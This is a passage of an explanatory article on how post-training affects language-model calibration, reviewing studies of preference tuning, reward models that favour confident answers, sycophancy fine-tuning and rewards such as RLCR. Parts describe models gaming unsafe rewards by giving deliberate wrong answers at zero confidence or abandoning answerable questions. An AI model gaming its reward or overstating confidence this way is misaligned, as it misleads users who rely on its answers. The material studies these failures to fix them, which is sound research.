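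Training also improved the model's searches. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, both forecast slightly better from the articles the trained model had found. But more than half of the trained model's advantage over the untrained one remained when neither had any articles, so much of what it learned was to state better probabilities by default. The experiment compared forecasts and didn't check the written arguments. It also used GRPO without the division, so it can't rule out that a model trained with the division would pay less attention to the evidence.

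## How calibration changes after preference tuning

Developers tune most assistants on sample answers, preference labels and answer keys. The tuned model is usually more overconfident than the base model, which has only learned to predict text. Rewards based on a proper scoring rule can teach a forecasting model to state well-calibrated probabilities, but most assistants are never trained with them.

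Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the model's calibration worsened after tuning with human feedback. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that later model releases dropped this comparison, so current evidence comes mostly from open models, whose base and tuned versions anyone can download.

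### Base and tuned versions compared

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) tested seven pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options. Both papers used internal confidence, the probability the model assigns to an option.

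| Model | Test | Accuracy, base and tuned | ECE, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 62.8%, 69.1% | 0.066, 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU | 74.0%, 79.3% | 0.057, 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | MMLU | 81.4%, 83.2% | 0.040, 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 73.0%, 74.5% | 0.103, 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU-Pro | 49.4%, 47.8% | 0.04, 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU-Pro | 43.6%, 43.1% | 0.06, 0.45 |

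Calibration got worse in every pair, whether accuracy rose or fell. The MMLU and MMLU-Pro figures aren't comparable, partly because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues averaged over all four options, including those the model rejected, which tends to produce smaller gaps. Hu and colleagues found that the Gemma 3 models' average confidence on graduate-level science questions rose from around 40% to over 90%, with no matching gain in accuracy.

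These comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference labels, because the developer may also have trained the later version of the model on sample answers, answer keys and the outputs of other models.

### Confidence in its own answers

A tuned model is also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents that answer as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. They measured confidence in three ways: the internal probability of the word "true", a stated percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Across the six tuned models, confidence was higher for answers presented as the model's own by 16, 18 and 27 percentage points respectively. In GPT-5.2, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points.

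The experimenters asked for the model's confidence in all four options of each question, whether the user supplied the answer or the model appeared to have given it, so many of the model's "own" answers were ones it would not have chosen. Exactly one option is correct, so a consistent model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answers and from 198% to 315% when the model appeared to have given them. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

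This suggests that moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence figure could improve calibration. Doing so lowered the ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26 on average, depending on the measure, and required no training. An importer could paste the customs forecast into a new chat and ask how likely it is to be right. But this doesn't change the confidence or the hedges in the original answer, which is all most readers see.

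### Flagging its own mistakes

Preference tuning can also make a model less likely to notice its own mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) had the tuned model Llama 3.1 8B solve school maths problems and then check each answer, ending with a verdict of "pass" or "fail". They trained one copy with DPO to prefer correct solutions, and another to prefer correct verdicts. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

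| | Before DPO | DPO on solutions | DPO on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved correctly | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 19 of 41 (46.3%) |
| Correct answers flagged | 39 of 291 (13.4%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |

The share of errors that the model caught fell by more than 20 percentage points under both kinds of training. The samples are small, but each drop is a little over two standard errors. False alarms fell too, so the tuned models had become more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

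Whether this is a loss depends on how someone uses the flags. About half of the flagged answers were wrong before DPO and about two thirds were wrong after training on verdicts, so a flag became more informative. But a user who trusts every unflagged answer is worse off, because 7% of those were wrong before DPO and 9% to 10% afterwards. The labels in this experiment came from an answer key and no human raters took part, so the drop in flagging can't be a response to people's taste for confidence.

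### Confidence before and after reasoning

Further training can change a model's confidence in ways other than making it overconfident. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, each with a different method. One copy learned by supervised tuning to imitate correct solutions from a stronger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and a stronger teacher model supplies target probabilities for each word.

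The researchers measured internal confidence by how sharply the model's probabilities concentrated on a few possible next words. They used AUROC to check whether higher confidence went with success. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a value of 0.5 means confidence does no better than chance at telling them apart. It measures ranking rather than calibration, so adding ten points to every confidence figure would leave it unchanged.

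| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy of a vote over all solutions | Accuracy of a vote over the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before it began reasoning was higher on problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. Once it had written out its solutions, however, using its confidence to choose among them raised accuracy by 5.4 points. Distillation had the opposite effect. Confidence was most useful at the start, and late in the reasoning the model became more confident in wrong solutions than in correct ones. Two of the four test sets were recent editions of a competition with only 30 problems each, so small differences mean little.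 Still, a claim that tuning "damages confidence" needs to specify the kind of tuning and the point in the answer at which confidence was measured.

### When the reward model scores stated confidence

Leng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a biased reward raises stated confidence. They found that reward models favour answers with high confidence scores. When the researchers attached a low score to the better of two answers and a high score to the worse one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

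Researchers compared two public models before and after preference tuning, one tuned with PPO and the other with DPO. The models answered common-sense questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before tuning, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards.

Leng and colleagues then ran PPO on supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. One run used ordinary prompts. Another added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the score could affect the reward from the biased reward model. The remaining two runs also included requests for scores but used a corrected reward.

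The first repair, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on four versions of each answer pair, combining the chosen and the rejected answer with high and low confidence scores. It minimizes

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

where R is the reward and σ is the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The first term is small when a good answer earns more with high confidence than with low. The second is small when a poor answer earns more with low confidence. After this retraining, the reward model could still tell the original answers apart about as well as before, but it preferred low confidence on the rejected ones.

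The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, gets a reward r̂ for the remaining text, and then computes

r = r̂ + w × (r̂ − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, w is 2, and Δ is a running average of recent rewards, updated at each step to 10% of the current batch's mean reward plus 90% of the old average. If Δ is zero, an answer given with full confidence scores 2 points when r̂ = 1 and −2 when r̂ = −1, and an answer given with zero confidence scores 0 in both cases.

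These are the results for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning first.

| Training | Accuracy, common-sense questions | ECE, common-sense questions | ECE, questions that invite common misconceptions | ECE, professional exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| PPO with confidence scores, biased reward | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
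| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.385 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.332 |

Ordinary PPO improved calibration in all three columns, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse. Across six test sets, each with and without written reasoning, PPO lowered Llama3-8B's ECE in nine of twelve comparisons, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level it uses, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On the common-sense questions, that sum rose from about 93% before PPO to 94% afterwards, while accuracy rose by nearly five points.

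Calibration worsened much more once the biased reward applied to the stated confidence scores. By the same calculation, average stated confidence rose to nearly 100% on the common-sense questions and the professional exams, and to 99% on the questions about misconceptions. The scores also became barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52. PPO-M avoided this using the same kind of prompts with a repaired reward model, so the bias in the reward model is the likely cause.

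PPO-M and PPO-C mostly lowered the model's confidence without making it better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. On the common-sense questions, AUROC was 0.58 after ordinary PPO, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.58 after PPO-C. Both methods kept most of PPO's benefits on tests of general helpfulness. MT-Bench scores, on a ten-point scale, were 8.00 for ordinary PPO, 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C.

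Both repairs use the reward model's scores instead of an answer key. That makes them easy to use, but a persuasive wrong answer can still earn more reward when stated with high confidence. PPO-C's reward is also linear in the stated confidence s, so the expected reward is highest at full confidence if the answer's expected score is above average, and at zero confidence if it is below. A proper scoring rule would instead make 70% the best confidence to state for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct.

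### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, explain the drift in internal confidence by preference collapse, in which tuning turns a majority preference into near-certainty. For two answers, collapse means that

π(first) / (π(first) + π(second)) > P(raters prefer first)

where π is the tuned model's probability for an answer. The magnification in the customs example, where a 55% preference became an 88% share of the model's answers, is a mild case. Xiao and colleagues argue that the habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct.

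They tested four open preference-tuned models, with ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20 on a mixture of exam questions. They chose these models because their calibration was poor, and the official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests. So the results show that the problem can be fixed, but not how common it is.

Xiao and colleagues' repair depends on whether a model is calibratable or non-calibratable. Suppose that, among perfectly calibrated models, the most accurate one answers 60% of questions correctly. A model below that threshold is calibratable, meaning that further training could in principle make it perfectly calibrated without lowering its accuracy. A model above 60% is non-calibratable, because no perfectly calibrated model is that accurate. They also prove that a model's ECE can't exceed the average distance between its probabilities and those of the ideal model.

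The researchers say that finding the threshold for a real model is an open problem. The threshold makes more sense as a limit on what a given kind of network can learn through training. It can't be a strict mathematical limit on the ECE of chosen answers, because a model that is right 85% of the time could have an ECE of zero by attaching 85% confidence to every chosen answer.

Xiao and colleagues repair calibratable models with ordinary supervised training on 3,000 exam questions and their correct letters. A model that puts 95% on the wrong letter gets a large penalty, so training reduces its confidence in wrong answers much more than it increases its confidence in right ones. A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This raises accuracy so much that Xiao and colleagues regard the models as non-calibratable, and they add a penalty to control confidence.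 The algorithm repeatedly groups questions by the model's confidence, measures accuracy in each group, and moves the group's confidence towards that accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy: before, repair, second version | ECE: before, repair, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 62.3%, 64.1%, 83.4% | 0.195, 0.024, 0.090 |
| Vicuna 7B | 43.4%, 44.8%, 60.2% | 0.142, 0.038, 0.047 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 62.1%, 66.1%, 85.1% | 0.156, 0.054, 0.099 |
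| Mistral 7B | 63.3%, 65.1%, 83.0% | 0.201, 0.065, 0.098 |

The simple repair also worked on a science exam that was not in the training data, where it cut Mistral's ECE from 0.132 to 0.042. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the repaired models' written answers beat the originals' 46% to 62% of the time, so the repair kept most of what preference tuning had taught. The training also needs its accuracy target. When the researchers trained only on the calibration penalty, accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing, even though ECE was near zero.

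A standard alternative is temperature scaling, which flattens a model's probabilities by dividing the scores behind them by a constant. It roughly halved the ECE of these models, but it can't change which answer a model ranks highest. Xiao and colleagues measured only the probabilities of answer letters, and did not test whether the repaired models also express better-calibrated confidence in words.

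### Mixing the old weights back in

Hu and colleagues found a repair that needs no training at all. A developer who has both versions of a model can average their weights, the adjustable numbers in the network:

weights of the mixture = (1 − λ) × base weights + λ × tuned weights

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned one. The main experiments mixed the two sets of weights along a curve, but a straight average worked similarly. The figures for Gemma 3 12B show the mixture's gains and losses.

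| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Instructions followed | Safety score on toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The even mixture of base and tuned weights was more accurate on exam questions than either the base or tuned model, and it halved the tuned model's expected calibration error (ECE). But it followed far fewer instructions and lost nearly all the safety gains from tuning. Adding back only 10% of the base weights preserved instruction-following, but lost about two thirds of the safety gain and reduced the ECE by only a fifth. The same 10% worked better for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of reasoning tasks, lowering its ECE from 0.198 to 0.074 without reducing its accuracy.

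Developers would therefore have to repeat their safety tests on any mixture, as Hu and colleagues warn. They suggest that tuning moves a model into a narrow region of weights where it is very confident and that averaging moves it back towards a broader one, but they offer no formal theory of why some mixtures outperform both of the models they combine. Averaging also undoes all the effects of tuning at once, so researchers can't tell from its success which part of the tuning caused the overconfidence.

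### How much of the drift do raters cause?

Internal confidence can rise even when every label is correct. Suppose a model faces many customs questions that look alike to it, and "yes" is the right answer to 70% of them. It starts out writing "yes" 70% of the time, which is perfectly calibrated. Now the developer gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so "yes" earns 0.7 points on average and "no" earns 0.3. With β at 0.1, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of "yes" by

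exp((0.7 − 0.3) / 0.1) ≈ 55

which takes them from 7 to 3 up to about 127 to 1. The model now writes "yes" 99% of the time. It is right on 70% of questions, up from 58%, so the training has worked as intended, but the probability behind its answer no longer says anything about its chance of being right.

This sharpening doesn't explain overconfident wording. The tuned model could still write "yes, with about 70% confidence", since the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Stated confidence changes when the reward or the sample answers favour confident wording, as happened when Leng and colleagues used a biased reward model to score it.

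Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a similar argument about training objectives. Supervised training minimizes the difference between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its data, so it tends to produce a calibrated model if the data represents the task well. Reinforcement learning and DPO optimize for rewards or preferences instead, which concentrates probability on the favoured answers. They tested this by training Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same material from seven question sets.

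| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training was clearly the best for calibration. But expected calibration error (ECE) also fell under GRPO and DPO, even though the paper's abstract says both methods degraded confidence reliability. Only AUROC under DPO got worse. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows which methods can repair an overconfident model but doesn't show how each would affect a well-calibrated one.

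Supervised tuning doesn't always help calibration. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned models on sample answers in widely used languages and tested them on benchmarks covering 29 and 42 languages. Confidence could rise significantly even in languages with little training data, while accuracy improved little or not at all. Xie and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues probably got better results because they trained on the kind of question they tested, so their models could learn how often they were right.

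A model can also copy overconfidence from another model. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation typically produces a student model that states confidence near 100%, like its overconfident teacher. To correct this, the student attempts each question several times during training and learns to state its own success rate.

The chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's replies, plays a smaller part. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the tuned models with and without it. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the template, and 0.220 with it. The template therefore accounts for about a sixth of the total rise, and the rest comes from everything else that happened during tuning.

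Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with users who were wrong. Each training prompt contained a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it and 0.2 for hedging, and lost 1 point for contradicting it. Confident wording earned up to half a point more. Sahoo then measured the model's internal confidence on 1,000 exam questions that had no planted answers.

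The ECE rose from 0.097 before this training to 0.103 afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The comparison with a copy tuned on correct trivia answers was also inconclusive. Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. The margins of error rule out a rise as large as 0.1 from this training run, but not a rise of 0.03.

The result is only weak evidence about raters. The training was short, and before it began, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled replies. The measurement covered only the probabilities of answer letters, although part of the reward was for confident words. Rewarding agreement with errors also differs from a rater's mild preference for answers that sound sure.

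These studies show that a model's internal confidence can become inflated without any human raters. A biased reward has been shown to inflate stated confidence, at least when the reward model can see a confidence score. Nobody yet knows how much of that bias came from people.

### An experiment to isolate the raters' share

A direct test would train several copies of one supervised model on the same pairs of answers, changing only the labels between copies. The answers should vary in how much confidence they express, and the questions should have known correct answers.

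| Source of the labels | What can change the model's confidence |
|---|---|
| Random choice | The algorithm and the text of the answers |
| An answer key | The same, plus sharpening towards correct answers |
| Raters who see the answers as written | The algorithm, the text and all the raters' preferences |
| Raters who see the answers with hedges and confidence scores removed | The same, except for reactions to expressed confidence |

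All copies would train on the original, unedited answers. The difference in overconfidence between the last two copies would measure how much the raters contributed to it. For a forecast such as "about 70%", removing the probability would remove the answer, so those raters would have to judge the reasons alone. The same method could measure outcome bias by adding a group of raters who knew how each question had turned out.

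Every copy should stop training at the same distance from the starting model, because more training causes more sharpening. The experimenters would need to measure both stated and internal confidence, since one can change without the other. They would also need to repeat each training run to average out chance differences.

They would also need enough test questions. Sahoo's margins of error imply that a difference of 0.006 in ECE would take nearly 40,000 questions to reach two standard errors, if the errors in the two measurements were independent. Since every copy would answer the same questions, somewhat fewer might be enough. A difference of 0.06 would have been detectable with the 1,000 questions Sahoo used.

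## Rewards that make honest confidence the best policy

A developer with an answer key can train a model without raters, so raters' preference for confident wording doesn't affect the reward. But the usual reward, 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, still gives guessing a higher average score than saying "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never a model's best choice under right-or-wrong scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct. They use this to explain why hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods stated confidently, survive tuning. They explain separately where hallucinations come from. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays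 in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before tuning. Tuning could teach it to admit ignorance, but developers compare models on benchmarks that give no credit for that.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a passable answer containing a falsehood. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy and would rank first on most leaderboards. The argument shows that these scores favour guessing,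 but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing they cause.

### A price for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At 80% it can expect 0.2 and should answer.

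Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when there is none and hold back when it is high. One model could then score best whatever the penalty. If the penalty is unstated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the scoring rule.

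They tested this on four models, using a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers each question twice and abstains unless it judges the two answers consistent.

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated: without and with the safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1: without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
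| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it for all four if they used the stated penalty. Stating the penalty in the prompt was not enough to make the models act accordingly. When it was 3 or 9 points, every model scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering.

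Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that a choice between answering and abstaining rules out "I would guess". The importer in the customs example needs an estimate such as "about 70%", because they can't plan around "I don't know".

### Paying for the stated confidence

Damani and colleagues keep the answer and reward the confidence attached to it. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives

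reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. The expected rewards for stating 30% and 100% are

0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) − 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.09

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

The plain right-or-wrong reward pays 0.3 in both cases, so it gives the model no reason to prefer the honest figure.

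If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is right. An answer with a 70% chance therefore has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's actual chance. It does not need to abstain, because stating a low confidence warns the reader just as well.

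### When a deliberate mistake pays

The Brier score alone would make a poor reward, since a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. In RLCR, that answer gets a reward of 0. An honest attempt with probability p of being correct gets p² on average, which is never less than 0, so it is always at least as good.

Other scoring rules don't offer the same protection. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with a 30% chance has an expected reward of

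0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 = −0.31

and a deliberate mistake at 0% confidence still earns 0. Mistakes pay better whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%. A bigger prize for correct answers lowers that cutoff but can't remove it, because the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a correct answer's stated confidence approaches zero. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded score, one whose penalties have a maximum that the prize for a correct answer can match.

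Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out exactly which rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence is a best policy, and a better chance of being right never earns less, when

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 and f(0) ≥ g(0)

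The equation on the left makes honest confidence optimal. The condition on the right requires that a correct answer given with almost no confidence earn at least as much as a wrong one. If the Brier penalty has weight k, a correct answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so k can't exceed 1. With k at 2, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns more on average than an honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of being correct.

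Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards. They used two datasets. One contains questions about several source texts, some of which the researchers removed to make the questions harder. The other, DeepMath, contains difficult mathematics problems.

| Reward | Accuracy on text questions: easy, medium, hard | Accuracy on DeepMath: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7%, 42.5%, 21.0% | 53.1%, 39.4%, 41.9% |
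| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2%, 41.8%, 20.3% | 51.1%, 38.0%, 39.8% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 53.0%, 23.2%, 9.6% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2%, 6.2%, 2.0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Brier score only | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Under the unsafe rewards, the model gave up on hard text questions proportionally more often than on easy ones, as the theory predicts. Sometimes it wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This is honest, and may even be what a reader wants when the question is hopeless, but the model also gave up on many questions it could have answered. The double Brier score did no visible harm on a third dataset of mostly easier mathematics, so a developer who tested only on similar questions could miss the flaw. The logarithmic score did not make the model give up in this way when Tan and colleagues cut its weight to about a fifth.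 They also suggest keeping the stated confidence slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

### Calibration on familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unrelated sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

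| Training | Accuracy, familiar task | ECE, familiar task | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the familiar task, with accuracy about one point lower than under the right-or-wrong reward. The right-or-wrong reward also reduced calibration error on that task, because accuracy rose so much, but increased it on new tasks. RLCR's expected calibration error (ECE) on new tasks was 0.21, about half the untrained model's but still large. A model that always stated 80% confidence and was right 59% of the time would have the same error.

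RLCR also prompts the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward for the same analysis lowered its ECE on the familiar task only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

A second run, on mathematics, had more mixed results. RLCR cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but on new tasks the model was 1.6 points less accurate than one trained with the right-or-wrong reward. Giving the model sample uncertainty analyses before RLCR produced the best calibration, but accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

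*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with three models trained on mathematics. RLCR roughly halved the ECE on new tasks for each model, to between 0.20 and 0.28. It also lowered accuracy on mathematics, by between 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 7.4 points for a version of Llama that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The paper tested a rival method in which the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward penalizes any gap between the two when the answer is right, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This method lowered the ECE on new tasks to between 0.16 and 0.19 and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

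*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score in supervised training, without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, then assigns a probability to each possible confidence figure from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier score across these figures, weighted by their probabilities. Since the answer is already fixed, the model gains nothing by choosing a wrong one. Training on a single dataset reduced average ECE over five datasets from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B.

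All these methods change a model's stated confidence. A right-or-wrong reward can also distort its internal confidence. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows this for GRPO. It proves that GRPO's updates widen the average gap between the model's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. A few very wide gaps can raise that average even if, in many other pairs of answers, the model is more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one. The paper's alternative method gives little weight to pairs that are already well separated. It also ignores correct answers to which the original model gave very low probability, on the assumption that these are lucky guesses. In tests on mathematics, it improved the ranking of right answers over wrong ones by up to 15% over GRPO, with similar or better accuracy.

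### One reward for every threshold

Averaging the abstention penalty over all thresholds produces the RLCR reward formula. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) arrived at this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* after a more direct approach failed. They had written a random threshold into each training prompt, using Kalai and colleagues' wording, and applied the matching penalty. The model learned to refuse more questions, but its refusals barely depended on the threshold. It declined too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

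They then had the model answer every question and state a confidence q. A fixed rule shows the answer if q is at least t and replaces it with "I don't know" otherwise. For each threshold, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which keeps the break-even point at t. If every threshold from 0 to 1 counts equally, the average reward is

2q − q² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

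These rewards are the same as RLCR's. At 70% confidence, for instance, both methods give 0.91 for a right answer and −0.49 for a wrong one. The derivation shows that the Brier reward prepares a model for users with every possible tolerance for error. A user can choose a threshold after training without the developer having to retrain the model. Giving more weight to very low and very high thresholds leads instead to a logarithmic reward with capped confidence.

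Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard problems. It solved 39.5% of them after training with the Brier reward, against 36.1% with a right-or-wrong reward, and its smoothed ECE fell from 0.560 to 0.177. GPT-5, which they prompted for confidence but did not train, solved 68.0% with a smoothed ECE of 0.160. The small model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.71 for GPT-5.

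They describe calibration as a skill that carries over to other subjects, and their results on SimpleQA partly support this. The model saw no factual questions during this training, yet its calibration error on SimpleQA fell from 0.821 to 0.459. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451, but the small model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. With so few correct answers and an error that large, its stated confidence must still have averaged around 50%.

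### Confidence in each claim

A biography or a market report may contain dozens of claims, and readers can't tell from a single confidence figure which ones to check. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to break its answer into claims and attach a confidence to each. An automatic fact-checker compares the claims with evidence it retrieves.

Combining accuracy and calibration in one reward, as RLCR does, worked badly here. As the model's claims became more accurate, it could get most of the reward by giving all of them high confidence. GRPO also compares whole answers, and two answers to the same prompt usually make different claims, so differences in content affect the rewards much more than differences in calibration.

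Liu and Wang therefore separate the two goals. They first pair answers that make identical claims but differ in their confidence figures, which another model has corrected in one answer to fit the fact-checker's verdicts. They use DPO to teach a preference for the corrected answer. Then they reward accuracy alone and leave the confidence figures out of the update. Each correct claim adds 0.4 points and each incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. This rule applies Kalai and colleagues' penalty to each claim, with t at 0.6.

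On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189, so the confidence figures became less reliable. On another test of long answers, ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136.

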